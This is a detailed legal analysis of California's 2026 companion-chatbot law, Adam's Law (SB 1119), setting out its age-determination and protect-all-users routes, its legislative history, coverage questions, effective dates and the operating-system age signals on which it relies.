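# Adam's Law: determining every chatbot user's age or protecting all users as minors

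## What Adam's Law requires and how the choice arose

Adam's Law, which California enacted in September 2026 as Senate Bill 1119 (SB 1119), regulates companion chatbots, which are AI systems that converse in a human-like way and can keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. Under section 21811 of the state's Business and Professions Code, anyone who offers such a chatbot in California "shall do either of the following": determine the age of each user, or give every user, adults included, the "protections afforded to children". GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which does not allow a service to treat all its users as adults without determining their ages.

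The determination route, in subdivision (a), has two steps. The operator first looks to the Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), a 2025 law under which the operating system of a phone or computer sends apps a signal with the user's age bracket. If that does not settle the age, the operator must apply a test from California's 2024 social media law (SB 976). The test is whether a company has "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor". In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026), two lawyers at the firm ZwillGen, give the web browser as the main case in which an operator will need this second step.

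The protect-all route, in subdivision (b), requires no age check. The operator instead applies the law's child protections to every user. These protections cover design, content, parental controls, data and advertising. Some are default settings that only a parent may change, and on this route they stay locked for each user until the operator has "actual knowledge" that the user is not a child.

Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family sued the chatbot's maker, OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. *A Victory for Children*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office, includes a statement from his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, welcoming the bill's passage. The press release presents ChatGPT's part in the death as fact, as does one of the legislature's analyses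 of the bill, but the analyses by the two chambers' privacy committees present it as an allegation.

### Who and what the law covers

The definition of a companion chatbot comes from an earlier California law, SB 243 of 2025. It covers any AI system with a natural language interface that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, with some exclusions, such as customer-service bots. The definition depends on what the system can do, regardless of how its maker advertises it. Eichen and Leong therefore expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions.

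Legislative staff disagreed about whether general-purpose chatbots can be companion chatbots. California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis from June, distinguished companion bots such as Replika from "general-purpose models like ChatGPT or Gemini". Two weeks later, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) named ChatGPT and Gemini as systems that can be companion chatbots. The wording of the definition favours the second view, though that is a reading of the text, not a ruling by a court or regulator.

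An operator is a person who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California. The definition has no minimum size, so it covers a two-person start-up as well as OpenAI. "Child" and "minor" both mean anyone under 18.

Age assurance covers any method of finding out how old a user is, or at least which age range the user falls into. The weakest form is self-declaration, in which the user types a birth date or ticks a box. Age estimation infers a probable age from a face, behaviour or other data. Age verification relies on an authoritative record, usually a government identity document. Under the Digital Age Assurance Act, the operating system passes on an age that it collected when someone set up the account, a signal that fits none of these categories neatly. Several committee analyses say that operators must "verify" ages through this signal, but the enacted text uses "determine",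 which is more accurate because nobody need have looked at a document.

### SB 243 and the reward for not asking

SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was California's first statute aimed specifically at companion chatbots. Some of its duties covered all users, including maintaining a protocol against suicide and self-harm content. Three others applied only to "a user that the operator knows is a minor". For those users, the operator had to disclose that the chatbot was AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

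On its plain wording, SB 243 puts the burden on operators that find out a customer is a minor. For example, two operators might have the same 15-year-old customer. One asks for a birth date at sign-up, gets an honest answer and now owes the customer all three duties. If it neglects them and the customer is injured as a result, the law allows a lawsuit for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The other operator never asks, so it does not know that the customer is a minor and owes none of the three duties.

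The size of the reward depended on the meaning of "knows", which SB 243 left open. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, published in the month Newsom signed SB 243, noted that the meaning might depend on what information an operator collects and on how the law fits with AB 1043. The question is especially hard for chatbots because users talk about themselves. If a teenager mentions an upcoming sixteenth birthday, the operator has a record of it, but it is far from obvious that a company "knows" something in a chat log that no employee has read.

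AB 1043 would have closed part of the gap by itself. It requires app developers to request the age signal when a user downloads and launches an app, and it treats a developer that receives the signal as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if the developer "willfully disregards" it. Under one reading of how this combines with SB 243, developers could not have claimed ignorance by disregarding a signal from 2027 onward, even without Adam's Law. SB 243's incentive to avoid learning a user's age would have remained only where there was no signal.

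Padilla, who wrote SB 243, proposed another fix in SB 300, which would have changed the level of knowledge that triggers the duties. Senate committees described the new threshold differently, one as actual knowledge and the other as constructive knowledge, meaning what the operator ought to have known. Under either standard, an injured child's lawyer would still have had to prove something about the operator's state of mind.

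Adam's Law drops that inquiry. It deletes SB 243's three known-minor duties and applies the choice in section 21811 to every user from the outset. An operator that has not determined a user's age must treat that user as a child, so not knowing a user's age now increases its duties. On the protect-all route, section 21811(b) lets the operator unlock the default settings once it learns that a user is an adult, whereas under SB 243 learning that a user was a minor added obligations. According to Eichen and Leong, many other states' chatbot laws still make their protections for minors depend on whether the operator knew, or had reason to know, the user's age.

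An operator that chooses to determine ages may still gain commercially each time a check classes someone as an adult, so it may be tempted to check carelessly, where before it was tempted not to ask at all. How much that matters depends on how strictly the state enforces the quality of the checks.

### How one route became two

The bill grew out of Governor Gavin Newsom's October 2025 veto of AB 1064, which would have barred companion chatbots for children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of conduct such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom, who signed the less strict SB 243 the same month, wrote that AB 1064 might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of the tools, and promised to work with legislators on a new bill. Early in 2026, Common Sense Media, the advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on the subject. Other child-safety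 and civil-society groups attacked its content and the idea of a company writing its own rules, and the two sponsors halted it. SB 1119 and a near-identical Assembly bill, AB 2023, adopted the ballot measure's framework.

Padilla introduced SB 1119 on 17 February 2026. The 25 March version gave operators no choice but to establish users' ages in line with the Digital Age Assurance Act. In a letter of 14 April, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce and four other trade groups opposed the bill unless amended, but welcomed the use of an existing system "instead of mandating that companies create some new technology or mechanism to estimate age". They argued that a second system would be costly and might produce conflicting answers. They also asked the legislature to wait and learn from SB 243, which they wrongly described as taking effect in July 2027,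 when only its annual reporting duty starts.

The same letter complained that the draft placed some duties on operators toward "users" without defining the word, and so seemed to regulate chatbots for adults even though its title was about children's safety.

The protect-all route first appears in the record six days later, as a suggestion from committee staff. California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) proposed that the bill's author might let operators apply the children's settings to all users "to provide an alternative to age verification". The staff gave no further reason. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022, which the trade association NetChoice has fought in court, contained a similar choice. In response to the industry letter, the same analysis suggested confining the bill's provisions to "child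 users". The two suggestions are compatible. The law would require protections only for children, and adults would come under them only where an operator preferred that to checking ages.

Senator Padilla, the bill's author, accepted the alternative at once. On 21 April, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) already described two options and said the bill "does not require an operator to guess" who is a child. The amended text of 28 April contained both options. No senator voted against the bill in any of three committees, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1119* (2026), and the full Senate passed it 39–0 on 19 May.

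Age assurance drew little argument in the Assembly. Supporters wrote about suicides, flattery and the sale of what children confide to chatbots, and the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy left age checks out of its list of what the bill would achieve. Industry focused on audits, liability and vague prohibitions. Among those asking for changes, only Oakland Privacy is on record as addressing who should receive the protections, and it wanted the bill to cover all users. The committee's summary does not give the group's reasons, but the change would have made age checks unnecessary.

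The trade group TechNet argued that because the definition includes general-purpose systems, the rules must also suit "general productivity assistants accessed by a 17-year-old for school work". TechNet was speaking of minors, but the point applies more strongly to protecting all users as minors, because a 40-year-old using the same assistant for office work would get the same settings. TechNet also complained that the bill duplicated SB 243's duties toward known minors. The final text addressed this by deleting those duties.

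The Assembly privacy committee's staff valued the device signal because developers would have to treat it as the primary indicator of age, and so could not "turn a blind eye" to children on apps meant for an older audience. This is the case against SB 243's knowledge standard. It is persuasive for users whose devices send a signal, but does not address other users.

The fallback to the 2024 social media law covers the rest, and it was added late. The detailed June summary of the 28 April text describes both routes but not the fallback. The privacy committee's analysis of the next version, the 25 June text, does not mention it either, but this is weak evidence because the analysis also omits the protect-all route, which was in the bill before and after. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists two further amendments on the Assembly floor, on 17 and 28 August, and the enacted text contains the fallback.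 One of the August amendments most likely added it, though the June version may have. If it was added in August, the policy committees had already finished with the bill.

The addition changed the terms that industry had praised in April. Under the Attorney General's proposed regulations for the social media law, acceptable methods include facial age estimation and government identification, but self-declaration is not enough. An operator that has browser users and chooses to determine users' ages may therefore need the kind of age-estimation mechanism that the Chamber's coalition had been glad to avoid.

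On 31 August the Assembly passed the bill by 64 votes to 4, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's amendments by 39 to 0. In their press release, the bill's authors promised "mandatory age assurance" through the AB 1043 signal and did not mention the fallback or the option of protecting everyone. Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026.

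## Working out which duties apply, and when

An operator preparing for Adam's Law first has to decide whether its product is a companion chatbot, because the choice in section 21811 applies only to companion chatbots. If it is one, the operator then decides whether to let children use it, and most of the other duties depend on that decision. The duties start on different dates, and for the first half of 2027 the law seems to leave known minors with fewer protections than they have now.

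### Is the product a companion chatbot?

Adam's Law takes its definition from SB 243, whose text appears in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025). Nearly every product built on a large language model meets the definition's requirement of human-like conversation. It is less clear whether a general-purpose assistant is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and able to sustain a relationship, as the definition also requires.

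ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025) contrasted the social-needs requirement with the European Union's AI Act, which applies according to a system's intended purpose. A homework assistant may well meet the social-needs requirement if a lonely user can get it to act as a friend, even if its maker built it to help with algebra.

Whether a chatbot meets the relationship requirement may depend on its memory. ZwillGen thought in 2025 that a system capable of "multi-turn interactions" would likely qualify, which would cover almost any chatbot. Writing for the same firm about Adam's Law, Eichen and Leong described a narrower test, under which the system must be able to recall a user's past interactions. An assistant that starts every session afresh would likely meet the first test but not the second. The later reading fits the words better, since it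 is hard to sustain a relationship across several interactions without remembering any of them, but no court or regulator has endorsed it. Operators would probably gain little by switching off a chatbot's memory feature for some users, because the system would still be able to remember.

The Future of Privacy Forum expected "ongoing uncertainty" over scope, particularly for general-purpose products. The cautious course for the operator of an assistant with memory is to assume that the law applies, at the risk of doing some unnecessary compliance work. An operator that wrongly assumes it is exempt will have neither age checks nor protections in place when a prosecutor asks about them.

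The duties fall on whoever offers the chatbot to users, even if another company trained the model. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims read SB 243's "operator" to include any entity that deploys a covered chatbot, and Adam's Law uses nearly the same words. A small company that rents a model from a large developer and sells it as a virtual friend would therefore itself have to make the choice in section 21811.

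SB 243's most useful exclusion for ordinary businesses covers a bot "used only for" customer service, business operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance. Before the bill became law, Crowell's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* advised companies to consider limiting their chatbots' functions or documenting customer service or technical support as the primary purpose. Limiting the functions is safer, because a support bot that customers also use for companionship is arguably no longer "used only for" support, even if its documented purpose is support. ZwillGen read all the exclusions more narrowly, as covering only systems that cannot engage with emotional or sensitive subjects. The law sets conditions of that kind for games and voice devices, but not for customer service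 bots.

The definition does not cover a bot in a video game if it can reply only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. It also does not cover a stand-alone speaker with a voice assistant if the speaker does not sustain a relationship across interactions or produce outputs likely to elicit an emotional response. This second exclusion applies to the device, so it would not extend to the same assistant offered as a phone app.

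Adam's Law adds exclusions for colleges and employers. A college is not an operator when it provides a chatbot exclusively for educational settings, and neither is an organisation that provides one exclusively to its own personnel for work. The version the Assembly privacy committee analysed in July mentioned only employers and their employees, but the final text also covers contractors. High schools get no equivalent exclusion. Colleges and employers may still have duties under SB 243, because its definition of an operator contains neither exclusion.

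### Admitting children, excluding them or protecting everyone

Section 21811 lets an operator either determine every user's age or protect all users as minors. An operator that determines ages can then admit children or exclude them, and its duties depend on which it does because of how Adam's Law defines an operator. In the enacted text that GovBuddy reproduces, most of the chapter applies only to an operator "who allows child users once age has been determined". The exceptions, which also apply to operators that exclude children, are the choice in section 21811, a duty to publish a description of the age checks, and the enforcement section.

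| Duty | Determine age and admit children | Determine age and exclude children | Protect everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determine each user's age | Yes | Yes | No |
| Apply the child protections | To children | No | To every user |
| Assess and reduce risks to children before release | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Publish a document | Child safety policy | Description of age checks | Child safety policy, but unclear |
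| Notify parents and keep records after serious self-harm | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Undergo independent audits | Yes, with an exemption for smaller operators until 2032 | No | Unclear |
| Follow SB 243's rules for all users | Yes | Yes | Yes |

ChatGPT, for example, tries to distinguish minors from adults and lets minors stay. In August 2026 OpenAI began to roll out ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter safeguards. The company tries to enrol all young users automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). Registered users whom OpenAI's system detects as under 18 get a teen account (Koh, 2026, *mandate age checks on ai chatbots to protect minors*). The rollout began before Newsom signed Adam's Law, and it does not establish that OpenAI complies. A system that picks out likely minors and treats everyone else as an adult by default may not have determined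 every user's age.

An operator that admits children must assess the risks before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment must summarise the results of any evaluations for foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. If the operator tested only with public benchmarks, it must justify running no other tests. It must then take and document reasonable measures against the risks it found. One assessment can cover a set of comparable chatbots.

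If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must also notify a parent where practicable and preserve the relevant records for at least three years. Later, an outside auditor examines whether the operator has adopted policies to comply with the law and followed them. The Attorney General receives a summary of each audit and may obtain the full report "for cause", while the public sees a shorter summary.

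### Closing a service to minors

An operator that excludes minors avoids most of these duties but still has to determine its users' ages. Writing "adults only" into the terms of service does not determine anyone's age, so an operator that checks nothing must apply the child protections to all its users.

The excluder must also publish a high-level description of how it meets the age requirement and keep that description accurate. The description need not cover the chatbot's safety. An earlier version of the bill, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), also required excluders to explain how they approached the risk of foreseeable physical or financial harm. The last round of amendments removed that requirement, along with a general duty on operators to ensure that their chatbots posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors.

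The exemption appears to hold even when an age check fails. Suppose a 16-year-old passes as an adult on a service that bans minors. The operator has determined the user's age, though wrongly, and does not allow child users, so on a plain reading it owes that teenager none of the child protections. A prosecutor could argue that an operator that knows its checks let many children through is in effect allowing them, or that it never properly determined ages. No court has considered either argument. The teenager would still benefit from SB 243's rules for all users, including its suicide and self-harm protocol.

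An exclusion can be partial, as it was at Character.AI, a service on which people talk with AI characters. In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November (Fortune, 2025). Until then it limited these chats to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit further. To enforce the ban, it introduced an age-assurance system that combined its own tools with those of other companies, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Child-safety advocates praised the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would verify ages.

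The ban covered only one feature, so teenagers could still use the rest of the service. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, describes a teen version with restricted chat features and a two-hour daily limit. The company had told Fortune that it was building ways for teenagers to make videos, stories and streams with its characters.

Under Adam's Law, an operator in this position would have to check whether each remaining feature meets the definition of a companion chatbot. A tool that turns a prompt into a video probably cannot sustain a relationship. An interactive story in which the same character answers a teenager day after day might, in which case the operator would be admitting children to a companion chatbot and would owe the full set of duties. This too is an interpretation of the text.

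The ban's commercial effect is hard to isolate. On 12 October 2026 Character.AI announced that it had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy to arrange a court-supervised sale. The service was still running, but the company planned to wind it down if no suitable bid arrived. The Character.AI Team (2026), in *An Update on Character.ai*, cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". These could include the loss of teenage customers, but could equally mean the lawsuits that families had brought over teenagers' deaths and mental health crises. Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, thought the bankruptcy would not surprise anyone who had followed the company for a while. The bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence of whether a business can survive excluding minors.

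Closing a chat service also does not erase what its users have already written. The commentator Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, reports a $10 million offer for a package that includes Character.AI's app and its users' chat histories. The deal depends on transferring the records without asking users again. Adam's Law will prohibit operators from selling children's personal information gathered through a chatbot, but this rule applies only to operators who allow children. Read literally, it would not apply to a company that has since excluded them, although other privacy laws still might.

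### What a protect-all operator owes beyond the protections

It is unclear whether an operator that protects all users as minors must also carry out risk assessments, publish a child safety policy, follow the rules on serious self-harm and undergo audits. Those duties apply to an operator that allows children "once age has been determined", and an operator that protects everyone does not have to determine anyone's age.

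Taken literally, the phrase exempts the operator, which would owe only what section 21811(b) itself imposes, the rules in sections 21812(d) and 21813. The omission of risk assessments and audits from that list supports the literal reading less than it appears to. The list extends to adults protections that would otherwise cover only children, and risk assessments and audits needed no extending because an operator carries them out on a product as a whole.

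The phrase can also be read as a condition on operators that exclude children. On this reading, an operator avoids the extra duties only if it determines users' ages and then keeps children out. An operator that protects all users as minors lets children in, so the extra duties would apply to it. This reading fits the bill's history better. The version that the Assembly privacy committee analysed in July required operators generally to carry out risk assessments, and the committee's summary of who counts as an operator included no condition about determining age. Eichen and Leong also describe the duties as applying to platforms that allow children, though that does not settle the point.

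The literal reading could also leave a child without a claim under Adam's Law if the child was harmed on a service that had promised to protect everyone. The law lets an injured child sue over certain breaches of section 21812(d). If that section did not bind a protect-all operator directly, the operator could breach only section 21811(b), which the right to sue does not mention. The legislature wrote the law for children, so it is unlikely to have intended this result.

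The literal reading may not help an operator with an app much. The app will receive the device's age signal, which counts as actual knowledge of the user's age range. A court might therefore find that those users' ages have been "determined", even if the operator prefers to protect all users as minors. The argument for exemption is stronger for a service available only through a browser.

Until 2032, the question about audits matters mainly to large companies, because operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year are exempt. Risk assessments have no such threshold. The chapter gives no agency an express power to settle the question by regulation, so an authoritative answer would probably have to come from a court or an amendment. A protect-all operator that wants to be safe should carry out the risk assessment, which would be useful evidence of care even if a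 court later decided the law had not required it.

### The timetable

California statutes generally take effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs them, unless they set another date. Adam's Law sets 1 July 2027 for the sections on child protections, serious self-harm, and data and advertising. It sets no later date for section 21811, which therefore applies from 1 January.

| Date | What changes |
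|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Section 21811 and the enforcement section take effect; SB 243's duties toward known minors end |
| 1 July 2027 | Child protections, risk assessments, published policies and duties after serious self-harm begin; SB 243's annual reporting begins |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for operators to test safety features with children and parents, and for the Attorney General to open a complaints system |
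| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the first audit of chatbots already on the market, unless the operator is exempt |
| 1 January 2032 | The audit exemption for smaller operators ends |

The bill's drafting history supports the January date for section 21811. The mark-up on CalMatters shows that the last amendments added the July start to the three delayed sections and changed other words in section 21811 without delaying it. The omission may have been an oversight, but the wording leaves little room for a later date. An excluder would therefore have to determine ages from January and publish a description of its method from July.

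Those amendments also relaxed the timing of risk assessments. The previous version required one by 1 July 2027 and another before the release of each new or substantially modified chatbot. The enacted text drops the fixed deadline. On a plain reading, a chatbot already on the market in July 2027 needs no assessment until its operator materially changes its functionality or performance. Products that change every few months may soon need one anyway.

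The first audit moved from July 2027 to January 2029. A chatbot that first becomes public after that date must be audited before launch. Audits then recur every two years, or sooner if a substantial modification increases the risk to children. The act contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on AB 1405, a bill on registering AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that the bill became law on 9 September 2026. If it takes effect by 1 January 2027, as statutes normally do, the shorter version applies, which omits the detailed rules on auditors' independence and the requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury.

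The staggered start appears to leave a six-month gap in the protection of known minors. The same act deletes SB 243's three duties toward them without delaying the deletion, so those duties would end on 1 January 2027, but their replacements do not begin until 1 July.

Section 21811 does little to protect children before the child protections take effect in July. An operator that determines users' ages would learn which users are children but would have no child protections to apply to them yet. For an operator that protects all users as minors, the result depends on how a court would treat a reference to rules that are not yet in force. If the reference makes those rules binding at once, the operator must restrict every adult from January, while a competitor that determines ages has until July to protect even its child users. If the reference has no effect until the rules do, the operator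 has nothing to apply for six months, and any operator could claim to be protecting all users as minors while changing nothing. The second reading seems more natural, but no court has ruled on it.

Two bills might have narrowed the gap. Padilla's SB 300 would have amended the known-minor duties and kept them in force, but GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026) shows that it went to the Assembly's inactive file on 30 August. The previous version of SB 1119 also deleted those duties, but it set no delayed start for its general duty to avoid unreasonable risks to minors or for its data and advertising rules. The final amendments removed the general duty and postponed the other rules.

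Minors would still have some protection in the meantime. SB 243 still requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is AI when a reasonable person would be misled, to maintain a suicide and self-harm protocol, and to warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. People injured by a breach can still sue. A court might also be reluctant to find that a law meant to strengthen children's protections first removed some, but it would struggle to find anything in the text that delays the deletion. Operators that have already built SB 243's features for known minors can avoid the problem by keeping those features on until July.

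## Determining age from the device's signal

The determination route starts with the Digital Age Assurance Act, which the legislature has already amended once. When Governor Newsom signed the Act in October 2025, he asked the legislature to address complaints from streaming services and game developers, whose customers often share accounts and devices. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, who wrote the Act, responded with AB 1856. LegiScan's *California AB1856* (2026) records the Assembly's final vote as 69 to 0, and the bill became law on 10 September 2026, the same day as Adam's Law. In late November, Alajaji (2026) still expected the Act to take effect on 1 January 2027, writing in the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect*.

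### From account setup to the operator's records

Under the enacted text of AB 1856, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, the "account holder" must be an adult or the parent or guardian of a minor. When the account holder sets up an account on a device, the operating system must require a birth date, an age or both for the device's primary user. It then works out which of four brackets the user falls into: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The operating system sends the bracket to apps, and may send only the minimum information needed to comply.

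AB 1856 also deleted a definition that made every "user" a child. That definition fit poorly with an age bracket for adults, which the determination route depends on.

The developer requests the signal when the app is downloaded and launched, from either the operating system or the app store, which must obtain the signal and pass it on. In the simplest case, the developer also operates the chatbot.

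Apps that ban minors must also request the signal. The Motion Picture Association wanted the Act to exempt developers who told app stores to block minors. In an April analysis, *Age verification signals* (2026), staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection objected that any developer who disliked the compliance work could then shut minors out.

Once the signal arrives, the developer counts as knowing the user's age range. The Act does not cover storing that range, but in practice an operator will need to attach it to the user's account. The developer does not have to request the signal at every login, though it may do so periodically to stay compliant. Without a new request, a user who was 17 at sign-up could keep the child settings long after turning 18.

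The Act has no rule for an account that receives two different signals, such as ages 13 to 15 from a teenager's phone and 18 and over from the family tablet. Treating the user as a child is safer. A phone is more likely than a tablet to belong to one person, and the child's signal is evidence that the adult signal is for someone else.

### When the signal counts on the operator's website

A developer's knowledge can extend from the app to its website. The 2025 Act applied it to every platform and point of access of the app. Versions of AB 1856 from the spring would have limited it to the device that sent the signal. The final text covers two situations:

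- any platform of the app, including the developer's website, through which the user may create an account for the same service
- any point of access, including the website, where the user creates an account or logs in from the device that sent the signal

Before the August amendments, a single sentence covered both situations and ended with the words "from the device". The amendments split the sentence and kept those words only for the second situation, which suggests that in the first situation the knowledge still applies when the user switches devices.

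| How the user reaches the chatbot | Does the operator know the age range from the signal? |
|---|---|
| The app, on a device that sent a signal | Yes |
| The website on that device, after logging in | Yes |
| The website on another device, after logging in to the same account | Probably |
| The website, without logging in | Probably not |
| The website, without ever having used the app | No |

The two uncertain answers rest on the wording alone, since no court has interpreted it.

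### Evidence that the signal is wrong

A developer must treat the signal as the "primary indicator" of age unless it has "internal clear and convincing information" that the user's age is different. If it has such information, it must rely on it, and is treated as knowing the age range the information indicates. AB 1856 added the rule about what the developer is treated as knowing. The 2025 text had left this open, and the Motion Picture Association complained that a developer with better information might still count as knowing the wrong age from the signal.

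The Act's examples come from family accounts and include the age a parent gives for the user of a subaccount, such as a child's profile on a streaming service. The list is not exhaustive, but "clear and convincing" is a demanding standard, which in court requires stronger proof than "more likely than not".

The override works in both directions, but a typed birth date may be stronger evidence in one than in the other. A user who once entered a birth date that made them 15 had little reason to lie, so the record casts real doubt on an adult signal. An adult birth date is much weaker evidence against a child's signal, because many minors have a reason to enter one.

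Operating systems, app stores and developers must not "prompt the user to change the user's age information". This plainly rules out a pop-up that tells a 16-year-old to edit the device's settings and unlock more features. It is less clear whether an app may invite a user whose device signals that they are a child to prove adulthood with an identity document. The committee's staff described the ban as covering prompts to "provide different age information", which would cover such an invitation more easily than the enacted text does. An operator could reduce the risk by describing its appeal process on a help page and letting users start it themselves.

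The Act also bars anyone from requesting a signal unless the Act or another law requires it. A developer may not ask for more information than it needs to comply, or share the signal with a third party for a purpose that the Act does not require. Read literally, the limit on sharing would stop an operator from sending the bracket to an outside age-assurance company. If a company supplies a chatbot inside another company's app and counts as an operator under Adam's Law, it needs the user's age, but the app's developer may not be allowed to pass on the signal.

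### Liability for an erroneous signal

The Attorney General can seek an injunction against anyone who violates the Act, and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. However, a developer that makes a good-faith effort to comply is not liable for "an erroneous signal". A court would consider the available technology and any reasonable technical limitations or outages. As Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* pointed out, the 2025 Act gave this defence to operating systems and app stores but not to developers. AB 1856 extended it to developers.

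It is unclear whether the defence also works against a claim under Adam's Law. The wording favours a broad defence, because it is not limited to liability under the Digital Age Assurance Act, whereas a separate clause on shared devices covers only liability that "this title" imposes. But the defence appears in the section on the Act's own penalties, and the Act's protections are expressly in addition to those in other laws.

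An operator has another argument that does not depend on the defence. Adam's Law requires it to determine age "pursuant to" the Digital Age Assurance Act. An operator that requested the signal, relied on it and had no convincing evidence against it has arguably met that requirement, even if the age was wrong. No court has considered either argument.

### New devices in January, existing devices by July

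From 1 January 2027, operating systems must require an age when someone sets up an account on a new device. For devices set up earlier, they have until the end of June to provide a screen that "allows" the account holder to enter one. Because the screen only has to allow this, the owner of an older device could apparently ignore it, and the device would then have no age to send.

If someone downloaded an app before 2027 and the developer has updated it since the start of 2026, the developer must request the signal before 1 July 2027.

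Section 21811 takes effect six months before older devices must be able to supply users' ages. During those months, an operator that chooses to determine ages may receive no age signal for many of its app users. It would have to use the fallback from the 2024 social media law for those users, or protect all users as minors until more signals arrive.

### How Apple, Google and Microsoft supply the signal

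Apple's Declared Age Range has been part of the iPhone's operating system since September 2025. An app submits up to three ages, and the phone returns the range that the user falls into. In places with age laws, according to Rijo's *Explaining Declared Age Range* (2026), the system instead uses the brackets in the local statute, and the user may be unable to refuse. Elsewhere, users can share their range always, never or app by app. Apple's *Age Range for Apps & Privacy* explains that the age comes from the birth date on the user's Apple account and that a parent controls the setting for a child in a family group.

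Apple's reply also indicates whether the user or a parent declared the age. In some regions it adds whether a payment card, a government identity document or another method confirmed it. These details could help an operator judge how far to trust a signal, but California's Act gives an age that someone typed in the same legal effect as one that Apple has checked. Apple's developer page, *Declared Age Range*, warns developers that they are "solely responsible" for complying with any laws that apply to their apps.

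Apple delays updating a user's age range after a birthday so that an app cannot discover the birth date by asking repeatedly. The old range remains until the anniversary of the original declaration, unless the user updates it by hand. Someone who declared an age in March and turned 18 in April could appear to be 16 or 17 for almost another year. Treating a new adult as a minor is safer for the operator than treating a minor as an adult, but it may annoy the user.

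Google's equivalent for Android is the Play Age Signals API. By default, it uses the same four age brackets as California, according to Google's *Use Play Age Signals API (beta)*. The API began returning signals in Brazil in March 2026 and later for Texas users who created accounts after 28 May. According to an earlier version of the page, Google would update a user's age range within two to eight weeks of a birthday; Apple might take much longer.

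Feng (2026) announced in *Delivering safer, age-appropriate experiences on Google Play* that Google would extend the system to all users worldwide by the end of the year. Parents would control it through Google's Family Link app, with age ranges "never shared by default". A voluntary system would not satisfy California's Act, which requires the operating system to answer a developer's request, so Google will presumably need a compulsory version there.

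Google's terms may also cause difficulty for an operator that has a website as well as an app. Google's *Play Age Signals overview* allows only the app that requested a signal to use it, but the Act can treat the developer as knowing the user's age on its website too. A contract with Google does not excuse an operator from a statutory duty, so the operator should ask Google how to comply with both.

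Microsoft was further behind. Its *Safe Participation Framework* (2026), published in September, presented a Windows Age API that would give developers "trusted age signals". TechRepublic's *Microsoft Confirms Windows 11 Age Signals for Apps* reported that the functions were not yet active and that Microsoft planned to enable them later in 2026. According to Bitdefender, the functions will at launch obtain ages only for people who sign in with a Microsoft account, and users will be able to deny apps access. Microsoft tells developers to provide a fallback and not to treat a missing signal as proof of any age.

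Coverage on computers remained uncertain. Rijo reported in September that Apple's check for whether a local age law applies to a user always came back negative on a Mac. California's Act covers computers as well as phones, so Apple would have to change this to comply.

App stores also give each app an age rating, but the rating does not determine a user's age. In developer notices headed *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, Apple announced a minimum rating of 18+ for apps with a virtual companion that engages users in sexual or romantic content. Developers must declare such features by 12 January 2027. The rating may keep some minors away, but the operator must still request the signal.

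### Where the signal fails

The Act does not require anyone to check the age that the account holder enters. Kelley Drye contrasted this with the laws in Utah and Texas, which require app stores to verify ages by commercially reasonable methods. California relies on an adult being present when a child's device is set up. If a 14-year-old sets up a phone alone and enters an adult's birth date, every app that requests the age signal will receive the same false information.

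The committee's staff wrote that asking users to type a birth date on each service "provides no real verification". That criticism applies equally when a child sets up a device unsupervised. The device signal has an advantage when a parent does the setup, because the child then doesn't have to enter a birth date in each app.

The signal describes only the device's primary user, so it can be wrong about who is using a shared device even when everyone is honest. Staff expected that a child with a subaccount on a shared device would seldom be the primary user, so the signal will often describe an adult. The Act does not hold the developer liable when someone other than the primary user is using the device, but this exemption does not protect the child.

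Some devices will send no signal, because the Act exempts anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets others copy, redistribute and modify it. The exemption appears only in the definition of an operating system provider, so a developer with an open-source chatbot app in Apple's store would apparently still have to request the signal. TechSpot's *California exempts Linux and open-source software from new age verification law* describes the exemption more broadly, as covering open-source software generally.

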